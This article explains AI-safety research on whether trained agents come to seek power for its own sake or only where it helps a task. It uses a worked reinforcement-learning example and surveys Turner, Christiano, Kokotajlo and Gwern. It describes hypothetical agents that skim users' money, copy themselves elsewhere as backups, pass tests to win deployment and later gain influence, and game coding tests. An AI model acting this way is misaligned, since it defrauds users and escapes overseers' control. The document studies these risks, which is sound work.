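# Intrinsic and Context-Bound Power-Seeking in Trained AI Agents

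## What makes power-seeking in a trained agent intrinsic or context-bound?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power may come from money, computing resources, access rights or influence over people. Researchers worry about power-seeking because a capable system with enough power could prevent humans from correcting it. Much power-seeking is ordinary and useful. For example, someone who asks an AI agent to run a long calculation wants the agent to reserve the computers it needs.

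It is less clear what an agent learns from a training history full of such bookings. Its power-seeking may become intrinsic, a standing drive to pursue power even when power serves no task the agent has or expects. Or it may be context-bound, appearing only where power helps with a task or where the situation resembles those in which power earned reward. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes much the same two outcomes, an inherent tendency to seek power and a tendency to reason towards seeking it in each task.

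### An agent that learns to reserve computing time

An agent is a machine that acts over several steps, where each later input depends on the results of its earlier actions (Schulz and Scheuber, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, 2026). It may be a language model with software tools, or a learner that never saw any text and keeps the moves that earn reward.

Suppose developers train an agent to run data-analysis jobs on a shared computing cluster. Before each job, the agent reserves machine hours. The cluster cuts a job off when its reservation runs out, and jobs often take longer than expected. After each job, the developers give the agent a numerical reward of 1 if the job finished and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 if the agent reserved more than the standard allotment. With the standard allotment 70% of jobs finish, and with extra hours 95% do, so the average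 reward is 0.70 for the standard allotment and 0.90 for the larger reservation. The developers run thousands of jobs of many kinds, and extra hours raise the average reward for every kind.

What the agent learns from this is a policy, a rule that leads from situations to actions. Here the policy takes in a job description and gives a probability for each size of reservation. It depends on the agent's weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Reinforcement is a change to those numbers that makes actions followed by high reward more likely in future. In the simplest version, one step of it looks like this:

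Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action becomes more likely. Over many jobs the pushes towards reserving extra hours win out, because that action earns more on average.

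The formula has no term for why the agent reserves the hours. Reinforcement strengthens whatever computation inside the agent produced the action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such a computation a cognitive pattern and gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab when it detects trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash brings reward, that circuit gains influence over what the robot does. In the cluster agent, a circuit that reserves extra hours when the job description is long would gain influence in the same way, as would one that estimates the risk of an overrun and one that favours having more hours over fewer.

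After training, the developers give the agent jobs unlike any it has met. How the policy acts on these jobs is its generalisation beyond training. The reward does not directly determine that behaviour, since it scored only the training jobs. Extra hours were useful in all of the training jobs, and several quite different rules would have earned the agent the same score.

### Power as a means and power as an end

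A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. A single choice often does not show which kind of goal the agent is pursuing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Eating them may be an end in itself, because she enjoys them more, or a means to something else. The paper shows that in certain environments, an agent that treats a person's means as ends brings about highly undesirable outcomes. An AI agent's own choices can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, an observer who sees only that an agent reserves computing hours cannot tell whether it wants the hours for their own sake or to finish jobs.

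Power is an unusual instrumental goal because it helps with so many others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines it in terms of the strategies available to an agent, each of which leads to a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions. On the simplest reading, the stronger position offers every distribution the weaker one does, and at least one more. For example, an agent with ten reserved hours can do whatever it could have done with six, by leaving four idle.

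Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random. Given a free choice between two such positions, this agent is more likely than not to take the more powerful one. If the stronger position widens the range in every direction, as more money, energy or computing power might, the agent takes it with probability 1. Tarsney cautions that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position will rarely widen the range in every direction. The extra hours on the cluster, for example, carry a penalty of 0.05.

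In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this conflates the claim that power would be useful for many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. For example, money would serve most of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

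The thesis doesn't require a standing drive. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about the idea before Bostrom, used the phrase "basic drives", but Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. Bostrom points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. Most taxpayers would stop filing if it were no longer required.

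Power can also be an end. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished three ways in which AI systems might come to hold too much power over humans:

- they pursue power as a means to other goals;
- they pursue power for its own sake, as a final goal;
- they gain power without aiming at it, for example because people hand it to them.

Most of the debate up to then had been about power as a means. Ngo considered power as a final goal important too, though it had not been explored in much depth. He suggested that an agent frames its goals in whatever concepts it has, so one that was always rewarded for accumulating resources might adopt that as its goal.

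Ngo's case is more direct than the cluster example. If an agent is rewarded for gaining resources, training directly reinforces amassing them. The cluster agent was rewarded for finishing jobs, and the hours only helped it do so. For it to develop a standing drive, the hours would have to become an end after serving as a means throughout training. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, has argued that this has a decent chance of happening.

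### Triggered habit and fresh reasoning

Context-bound power-seeking can come from habit or from fresh means-end reasoning, and the two are easily confused. An agent acting from habit has learned that job descriptions that look a certain way go with large reservations, so it reserves extra hours whenever it sees one, without needing to work out what the hours are for. An agent using means-end reasoning considers what would help with each new task, and reserves extra hours when it concludes that they would.

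*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment that animal researchers have long used to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it is full and watches whether it keeps pressing when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food, since food is now worth little to it, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit, because nothing has devalued the pressing itself. Experimenters have found that full rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Thousands of cluster jobs would resemble extensive training, though it would be rash to assume that a result about rats applies to AI agents.

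A habit and fresh reasoning differ most in the range of situations where they can lead an agent to seek power. If the cluster agent has only a habit of reserving hours, and someone asks it to plan a conference, the habit isn't triggered because the request contains no familiar kind of job description. An agent that reasons afresh can work out that the conference would go better with a larger budget and the password to the mailing list, and try to get them, even if it never handled money or access rights in training.

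Power-seeking of this kind can be very extensive without being intrinsic. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time, it will keep acquiring them. Bostrom also describes an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and turn against them once it expected that to produce more.

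Context-bound power-seeking can therefore still be harmful, and even broad. How much power an agent seeks when it reasons afresh about each task depends on the tasks and on how single-mindedly it pursues them. Ngo similarly noted that the argument that useful means lead to dangerous power-seeking applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from those means, and which follow them even to extreme outcomes. An agent that reasons carefully about modest tasks, and treats them as modest, may never seek much power.

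In Ngo's division, an agent that reasons afresh is pursuing power as a means. The triggered habit fits less neatly, but is perhaps closest to gaining power without aiming at it, since the agent books the hours without considering what they would allow it to do. Ngo's example of this is an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how this affects society.

### When the extra hours become useless

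Now suppose the cluster's operators let every job run until it is done, however small its reservation, and the agent knows this. Spare hours still count as power in Tarsney's sense, because the agent could use them for other computations, but they would not improve any job it has or expects. The agent now earns 1.00 with the standard allotment and 0.95 with the larger reservation.

For an agent that weighs up its options, the value of reserving extra hours is roughly

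(rise in the chance of finishing) + w − 0.05

where w is the value that the agent places on having the hours for their own sake. In training the rise was 0.25. An agent with w = 0 put the extra hours at +0.20, an agent with w = 0.10 put them at +0.30, and both reserved them. After the change the rise is zero, and the two agents part.

- The agent that reasons afresh has w = 0. It puts the extra hours at −0.05 and stops reserving them.
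- The agent with a standing drive has w = 0.10. It puts them at +0.05, so it goes on reserving them and accepts a lower reward.
- The agent with a triggered habit does no such sum. It goes on reserving extra hours as long as the job descriptions look the way they did in training.

So the habit and the standing drive produce the same behaviour here, for different reasons. Telling them apart requires changing the setting as well. For example, the agent could be moved to work that looks nothing like a cluster job, such as answering letters for a charity, where it has the chance to pick up money or access rights.

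| Situation | Triggered habit | Fresh reasoning | Standing drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar job, extra hours help | Reserves them | Reserves them | Reserves them |
| Familiar job, extra hours useless | Reserves them | Does not | Reserves them |
| Unfamiliar work, more power helps | Does nothing | Seeks power | Seeks power |
| Unfamiliar work, more power useless | Does nothing | Does nothing | Seeks power |

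The agent with a standing drive acts differently from both of the others only in the bottom row. Even there, its behavior is somewhat ambiguous, for a few reasons.

One is the size of the penalty for taking power. An agent with w = 0.02 has a weak standing drive, and it would turn down extra hours that carried a penalty of 0.05 but take them if there were no penalty. An agent that refuses power at one penalty may therefore still place some value on it.

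Usefulness also depends on what the agent believes. If the agent doubts that the new rules will last, or thinks it could use the spare hours to double-check its results, it has an ordinary instrumental reason to keep reserving them. To an observer, this may look just like a standing drive. The agent with the 32 paperclips would look the same way to anyone who assumed its work was finished.

Power-seeking also depends on exactly what the agent has come to value. It might value computing hours for their own sake and care nothing for money or access rights. It would then keep hoarding hours on the cluster and ignore every opportunity at the charity. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a still narrower goal, gathering resources in coding environments. An agent with that goal might pursue resources for their own sake, but only while writing code. Under the definitions used here, that behaviour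 is context-bound because it occurs only in situations like those that earned reward.

### Mixtures

A real agent need not be any one of these pure types. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "kludge" for a combination of motivations that together earn high reward, some of them active only in certain contexts. It cites Anthropic research on a model that cares about cheating its reward when coding but behaves well when chatting.

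We should expect mixtures because an agent that cared only about computing hours would reserve many of them, never finish a job, and earn no reward. If training does produce a standing drive, it must also produce something that gets the work done. The cluster agent might reserve hours out of habit for common jobs, reason through unusual ones, and also place a small value on the hours themselves.

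That small value would be hard to detect. Suppose extra hours would raise the chance of finishing a job by 0.04. An agent with w = 0 values the extra hours at −0.01 and does not reserve them. An agent with w = 0.02 values them at +0.01 and reserves them. The drive changes the agent's behavior only in close cases like this one, where it looks much like a slight overestimate of the risk of an overrun.

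The same difficulty arises in research on human behaviour. Habit and goal-directed control have long been treated as two ends of a spectrum, according to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), and the same action may come from either or both, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to its source. Ngo argued that people seek influence both because they reason that it is useful and because evolution has given them a drive towards power itself, and that it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

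## Why might training turn useful power-seeking into a standing drive?

If the cluster agent ends up with a standing drive, training must have strengthened a desire for cluster hours as a by-product of teaching it to finish jobs. Alex Turner has made the most direct case for expecting this.

### Turner's argument

In November 2024, Turner argued that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake as well as a means to other goals.

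1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is "a decent chance" that the reinforced circuits prioritise gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

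Turner concludes there is a decent chance that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. The full essay on Turner's website uses "likely" in both places.

The first premise is hardly in doubt, since developers already build agents to work this way. The second premise's claim about reinforcement is also safe, because the purpose of training is to strengthen what works. But the premise also includes the claim that the behaviour will generalise, and it leaves open which form of the behaviour will.

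The claim that many tasks involve seeking power holds only if "power" includes small things like machine hours and passwords, and even then it depends on what developers train on. In *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) describes a hypothetical agent called Agent-3. Only a tiny portion of its training consists of week-long work. Most consists of short tasks such as coding challenges and maths puzzles, and a maths puzzle gives an agent very little power to acquire.

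The benefits of power also tend to come late. An agent that spends its first hour winning a system administrator's trust gains nothing from it if the task ends in the second hour. A commenter on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* argued that we should expect training to instil sneaky power-seeking only so far as it brings benefits within the period that the reward covers, and thought this period was still too short for that. Reserving machine hours easily brings a benefit in time because it helps with the same job, but building influence over people mostly does not, at least while tasks stay short.

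The fourth premise requires the agent to try seeking power, because reinforcement acts only on what the agent does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of cheating that the reward would have favoured, because they never tried them. The solution a model learns can also depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try at the start, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A cluster agent that began by making its jobs more efficient might become very good at that and seldom ask for extra hours.

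Language models are less likely to overlook power-seeking as an option. In 2022 Turner doubted that a learner would come to seek reward as its main goal, partly because it would not know about reward early in training. Turner later withdrew this argument because language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. The same presumably applies to money, access and influence, which appear throughout that text.

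If the agent tries seeking power and gets more reward as a result, repeated reinforcement follows more or less automatically. The remaining premise, the sixth, depends on what that reinforcement strengthens.

### What a rewarded action strengthens

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which then makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those might include the thoughts that the shop is nearby and that the evening will be fun, and the routine for taking out a wallet. A thought about reward gets stronger only if the person was having one, so on this view reward does not give the learner a goal.

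Suppose the developers widen the cluster agent's work to twenty kinds of task, such as running analyses, booking travel and ordering lab supplies. Before each task the agent can take extra resources of some sort, perhaps machine hours, money or a password. To keep the sums simple, the reward is 1 if it takes them, because the task then succeeds, and 0 if it does not. Let the agent's policy be

π(take | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = r + v

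Here s is the current task, and r is a weight that applies whenever extra resources are available. Each kind of task also has its own weight v, which applies only to tasks of that kind. All the weights start at zero, so at first the agent takes the resources half the time.

We apply the earlier update, Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s), where θ stands for r and the twenty v's, a is the act of taking, and R is the reward of 1. We set the step size α to 0.1. The gradient is 1 − π for both r and the present task's v, and 0 for the other nineteen v's. The first time the agent is rewarded for taking, π is 0.5, so the update adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to both r and that task's v.

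Every task raises r, but only one task in twenty raises any particular v. By the time each v reaches 0.2, r has reached 4.0. The agent then takes extra resources in 98.5% of familiar tasks and in 98.2% of tasks of a new, twenty-first kind. If the developers had trained it to the same level on only one kind of task, r and v would both be 2.1, and it would take extra resources in 89% of unfamiliar tasks.

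Turner made the same point about reward in 2022. On a broad curriculum, solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own skills only narrowly. *The behavioral selection model* likewise predicts that training will update widely applicable patterns more than narrow ones, as when a language model learns general rules instead of memorising texts. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more diverse training makes reasoning about reward more likely to win out over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this holds only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In the worked example it carries over by construction, because hours, money and passwords all feed the same weight r, but a real network might treat them as unrelated.

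The example also leaves out the agent's judgement of whether extra resources would help. Suppose the network computes a signal that has strength c when they would help and is zero when they would not. If the signal has weight h, then z = r + c·h + v when it is on. Extra resources always help in training, so the signal is always on. Each update changes h by c times as much as r, so the signal's contribution to z, c·h, grows c² times as fast as r. The table shows an agent trained until z = 4.1.

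| Strength of the "would help" signal (c) | Takes extra resources in training | Takes them in an unfamiliar task where they are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% |

During training, the developers would see no difference between these three agents. The agent with the strong signal has mostly learned to take resources when they help, and when they don't, it takes them not much more often than the 50% it started from. The agent with the weak signal takes them almost regardless of whether they help. The reward does not determine c, which depends on how the network represented its situation before this training began. Turner would like training signals that depend on the network's internal activity, because both motives lead to the same rewarded actions.

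Some experimental evidence suggests that training strengthens the reasoning behind an action as well as the action. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers Turner mentored gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases for them, and it did so 28% of the time. They then discarded every answer that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

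After training only on honest answers, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. The likely cause is the reasoning included with those answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell. They also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers, and each cheated more when the instruction was missing than when it was present, so the effect does not come only from quirks of GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found the effect in one coding setting and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why leading models cheat.

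This result suggests that whether training turns power-seeking into a standing drive depends on how the agent reasons before it acts. If the cluster agent thought "more hours are always good to have" before making a reservation, training would strengthen that thought. If it thought "this job will probably overrun", training would strengthen the habit of estimating overruns, leaving the agent closer to fresh reasoning than to a standing drive.

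### From spare hours to spare copies

Turner illustrates the argument with two hypothetical cases. In the weaker one, the AI reserves slightly more computing power than it needs, "just in case". It negotiates so aggressively that it damages relationships that would have been worth more later. When it earns money online for its user, it skims a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner calls this mostly a statistical bias. Apart from the skimming, each decision could be an innocent mistake rather than power-seeking. Turner therefore predicts that, in situations outside their training, agents will seek power in ways that don't seem part of a larger plan.

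In the strong case, the AI copies itself to other computers as a backup. It might write in its reasoning that its current setup is vulnerable to interruption, and that spending a small sum to run a reduced version of itself elsewhere would best serve the user. In a human, we would call this motivated reasoning. The AI may sincerely believe it is on the user's side while it takes more and more power, supposedly for the user's benefit. It can do this without a long-term goal or any wish to harm anyone, and Turner allows that it might care deeply about people.

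If the AI cannot tell that it is rationalising, asking it to examine its own motives will not help much. Turner adds that when one AI grades another's actions, reading about power-seeking might activate the same circuits in the grader and compromise its judgement.

The strong case doesn't quite fit the sixth premise, which contrasts power for the AI's own sake with power for the user's benefit, because this AI sincerely means to benefit the user. Who benefits is separate from whether the power serves any task. If an agent hoarded machine hours for its user long after the user had stopped needing them, that would be a standing drive by the definition used here, but skimming money because it needed the money for some other goal would not be.

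The strong case also requires much more from training than the weak one. Over-reserving slightly extends behavior that training rewarded thousands of times, whereas the agent has probably never copied itself to outside computers and would have to work out how. The weight r in the worked example could produce over-reserving but not self-copying, because it only makes the agent more likely to accept an offer. For the strong case, training must have built something the agent uses to plan.

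### The parallel with sycophancy

Turner compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. People train chatbots to give answers that raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of flattering answers. When a chatbot gives such answers, training reinforces the circuits that produced them, across a great many conversations. Those circuits then probably work towards echoing the user's beliefs as well as answering the question.

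*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also discusses the two together. In one of its examples, a question-answering model has an incentive to influence the people it talks to so that it can avoid challenging topics.

The comparison is good evidence for the earlier premises, because sycophancy is a real and unintended result of rewarding something that raters like. It is weaker evidence for the last one. Ordinary users' questions closely resemble those in a chatbot's training, so a chatbot that flatters users may only be doing what earned approval in similar situations. Showing that it wants to please as an end in itself would require a situation that barely resembles training and where flattery is clearly useless. Flattery also immediately raises raters' approval, which is what such training scores, while extra machine hours earn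 reward only if the job they were for gets finished.

### Influence-seekers that pass every test

Turner's argument depends on tasks in which power is useful. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given a reason for concern that applies even when the tasks involve no power.

Suppose developers train an agent to mark school essays, a task that involves no money, access rights or persuasion. Suppose also that training happens to produce a version of the agent that wants influence and understands its situation. This version will mark the essays as well as it can, because the developers will deploy a good marker and discard a bad one, and being deployed gives it a chance to gain influence later. It therefore scores as highly as an agent that simply wants to mark essays.

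In *What failure looks like*, Christiano admits that he doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking agents. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead an agent to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so an agent might be doing roughly the right thing well before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence.

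This did not fully reassure Christiano. A sophisticated agent that still has an imperfect grasp of its intended goal could improve its score either by understanding the goal a little better or by seeking influence a little more, and nothing about training favors the first. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

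Turner's argument concerns power that helps an agent earn a high reward, while Christiano's concerns power that results from earning one. *The behavioral selection model* describes this causal difference in a footnote. Gathering resources during a coding task helps bring about a high reward, so it comes before training selects the agent. Long-term power comes afterwards, because developers deploy an agent that scored well.

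The two mechanisms also require different abilities of the agent. Turner's could work on a fairly simple learner, such as the one with the weights r and v, which does not know that it is in training. Christiano's influence-seeker has to understand what high scores lead to. That understanding lets it seek forms of influence that it never held in training, while Turner's over-reserving agent may never think of them.

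Christiano's argument applies to any agent that would find influence useful, whatever it ultimately wants. Bostrom's calculator of pi would seek influence only as a means, but it would pass the essay-marking test as easily as an agent that valued power for itself. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that training would not weed out a standing drive in a sophisticated agent, but no particular reason to expect that drive rather than one of the many other goals that would also pass.

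### How a means could lose its end

Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* gives a more specific account of how a means might become an end. Among the goals it considers for Agent-3 are proxies, things that correlated with reward in training but need not do so elsewhere. Kokotajlo counts generally useful goals as a special case of proxies. Learning things is often useful, so an AI might develop something like curiosity. Accumulating resources is often useful, so it might develop a drive to accumulate them. It might even develop a kind of boredom, since very repetitive situations are often traps.

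One of the forecast's examples is a network that learned to navigate mazes in which a piece of cheese always lay in the top right-hand area. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top right-hand corner. Going to the corner had been only a means of reaching the cheese, so this is a clear case of a network continuing to pursue a means that no longer served its purpose. However, the network was tiny, and the means was much simpler than power.

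In the forecast, an agent built on a language model at first gathers information and resources because it has worked out that they help it to be a good assistant. This reasoning uses computation and occasionally gets in the way. Because training rewards results, it gradually removes the reasoning and keeps the behaviour, until the agent gathers resources without considering what they are for. Kokotajlo says the goal has then become terminal, or at least terminal in a widening set of circumstances.

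An agent that no longer reasons about why power is useful may be left with a drive for power, or only with a habit tied to familiar work. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that pressure for speed might favour a collection of context-specific shortcuts, because these are quicker than a general drive. On the cluster, the fastest rule is to request extra hours whenever the job description is long, which doesn't require any concept of power. Pressure for speed explains why an agent might stop considering what the hours are for, but not why it would start to want money or passwords as well.

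Kokotajlo also describes an agent with a strong bias towards keeping its options open. The bias is nominally a rule of thumb that has proved useful for the agent's stated goals, but it is hard to remove, so the agent follows it unless it obviously conflicts with those goals. Such an agent would behave well in every clear-cut case and accumulate power in the unclear ones, much like the AI in Turner's weak case.

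The forecast lists some objections. All-purpose goals are rather specific compared with the other proxies an agent could adopt. The goals the developers intended and the goals in the written specification are also decent proxies for reward, so it isn't obvious why training would produce something else. The network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others, might also work against proxies.

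Kokotajlo and two others nevertheless put the chance that proxies and all-purpose goals would feature prominently in Agent-3's behavior at 50%, 80% and 50%. These figures are only a loose guide to the chance of a drive for power, because they cover every proxy, including a drive to increase score counters, and several kinds of goal can feature prominently at once. The three also gave an 80%, 90% and 80% chance to mixtures in which the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances. A drive for resources in such a mixture could well be context-bound.

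### From reinforced often to wanted for its own sake

The weakest step in Turner's argument is the last one, the inference that an agent wants power for its own sake because training often reinforced its power-seeking. Even if training often rewards the cluster agent for taking extra hours, we can't tell from the number of rewards alone which computation they strengthened.

Training can turn useful power-seeking into a standing drive only if the network already has an internal concept of power that covers hours, money, passwords and influence. Without one, training would strengthen several separate tendencies, and none would extend to a kind of power the agent had not encountered. Language models probably have such a concept, but they may not use it when deciding how many hours to reserve.

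Reinforcement must also favour this notion over the agent's judgement of when power helps. In the worked example, whether it did depended only on c. A capable agent that completes varied tasks has presumably become good at judging what each requires, so the signal would be strong and the drive weak. But if resources nearly always help, checking whether they do is wasted effort, and the squeeze Kokotajlo describes would weaken the signal over time.

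The strengthened notion must then work as a goal. The essayist Gwern saw no difference between such a drive and an ordinary instrumental one. In the comments on *Intrinsic power-seeking*, another reader paraphrased Turner as replying that the circuits are pieces of an algorithm, not little agents with desires. On this account, the agent as a whole has an intrinsic desire for power that does not come from any broader plan. This clarifies what Turner means but does not show that the pieces would add up to a desire instead of a bias.

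None of these assumptions is far-fetched. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that when training only approximately maximises the average reward, the resulting agent can pursue a proxy goal in new environments. A standing drive could therefore develop, but this doesn't show that one is likely, and the argument supports at most about "a decent chance" of it.

A flawed reward could make the step unnecessary. Some developers have an AI infer what people value from their choices, then train on the result. Common methods of inference fail to separate people's ends from their means, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The resulting reward might give the cluster agent credit for holding hours, because the people whose choices were studied always made sure to have some. Training would then reinforce hoarding directly, as in Ngo's case of an agent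 rewarded for accumulating resources.

How the agent views its own tendencies could also affect whether power-seeking becomes a standing drive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. An agent that noticed itself reserving hours it had no use for might decide this was wasteful and stop. Or it might reason, like the AI in Turner's strong case, that keeping spare hours is prudent, and apply the same reasoning to things it had never thought of reserving.

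## How does a standing drive differ from a sensible habit of keeping reserves?

People who keep savings seldom know what they will spend them on, but this doesn't mean they love money. An AI agent that takes requests from the public is in a similar position because it cannot foresee its next task. Gwern drew on this kind of prudence to argue that Turner's intrinsic drive was no different from an ordinary instrumental one.

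### Gwern's objection and Turner's reply

When Turner's hypothetical agent buys extra computing power "just in case", Gwern sees sensible behaviour, even if the agent cannot say what the extra is for. A widely used agent has to handle requests from huge numbers of people and other AIs while hardware fails and prices rise, and it would be useless if it gave up as soon as something cost slightly more than usual. Gwern likened a little spare computing power to insurance, or to the checks a programmer adds to new code, which usually do nothing but sometimes prove useful. This defence is weaker for the agent's private Bitcoin wallet, since an honest employee who wanted a contingency fund would ask for one.

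Gwern also pointed out that every decision-maker has to stop deliberating somewhere and act. A muscle contracts in response to a nerve signal, without weighing reasons, yet the movement still serves a purpose. Similarly, finding a circuit that produces power-seeking without reasoning about what the power is for would not show that the agent wants power for its own sake.

In a relayed reply, Turner said that the agent as a whole, not its circuits, desires power and seeks it "just 'cuz". Gwern did not understand this answer and did not pursue it.

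Gwern is right that every mechanism eventually just acts, but the muscle example also suggests how to tell a standing drive from prudence. When a person decides to sit still, the signals to the muscle stop, and so does the muscle. An agent is prudent if its estimate of its future needs similarly switches off its pursuit of power once power has no use. If the pursuit continues anyway, it is a standing drive.

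John Stuart Mill described human greed in similar terms in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He argued that money is originally worth only what it will buy, but many people come to want it for itself, and their desire to possess it is often stronger than their desire to use it.

An agent's judgement might dampen its pursuit of power without stopping it. Similarly, Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, considered reward signals from an evolutionary perspective and found a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic ones, with no hard and fast features separating them.

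Another commenter still thought the drive sounded instrumental, but compared it to having only a hammer. Seeking power works so often that the agent would lean towards it even on a problem where the best strategy doesn't involve it. Such an agent may be overestimating how often it will need a reserve, an error that better information could correct. Or it may take the reserve whatever it estimates. If it does this in all kinds of work, it has a standing drive by the definition used here, even if "bias" seems a more natural word.

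### Two predictions that fit both views

Turner drew two predictions from the argument that training reinforces power-seeking, and expected them to apply to systems built within three years of late 2024:

- agents are easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals;
- agents seek power in situations outside their training, but in ways that do not seem to belong to a larger plan.

Turner admitted that these were vague but said their failure would be at least some evidence against the hypothesis. Gwern answered that both already seemed true. Language models are easy to steer in general, and much of their behavior consists of useful rules of thumb that are hard to explain as part of a plan.

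That doesn't quite establish the first prediction, which compares power with other goals. A proper test would compare how much training it takes to make an agent hoard resources with how much it takes to make it do something else, such as keep its files tidy. But even if hoarding took far less training, a prudent agent could produce the same result, because it already knows how to get money and access and needs only a reason to get more.

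The second prediction has the same weakness. Suppose the cluster agent moves to unfamiliar work and keeps a few spare hours with no plan for them. It may value the hours themselves, or it may expect trouble it cannot specify. The success of Turner's predictions therefore could not count as evidence against Gwern's view, although their failure could count against Turner's.

### Power as average achievable value

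Turner's own earlier mathematics helps to explain why prudence and a drive look so alike. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model an environment as a set of states that the agent moves between, and a goal as a reward function that gives each state a number. The power of a state is then, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

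POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose power we want to know, such as "job finished, ten hours in reserve".
- R is a reward function, standing for one possible goal, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in s.
- E is the average over reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution D that says how likely each goal is.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much.
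- V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect to collect from s onwards, if its goal were R and it acted as well as possible.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The fraction at the front rescales the total. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction brings this back to 1, so power is a kind of average reward per step.

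For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, the average is 10/11. Each additional option increases the agent's power here, but by less than the one before.

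These figures depend on D. If D puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only the shut-down state, that state has the most power. Relatedly, Tarsney proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options. For example, whether a large budget gives an agent more power than an administrator's password may depend on what the agent wants to do.

Thorstad shows that counting options without asking what they are for can give odd results. His example replaces the shut-down state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that most reward functions favour staying on also implies that most favour entering Dreamland. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike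 and value them similarly. If so, we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of options.

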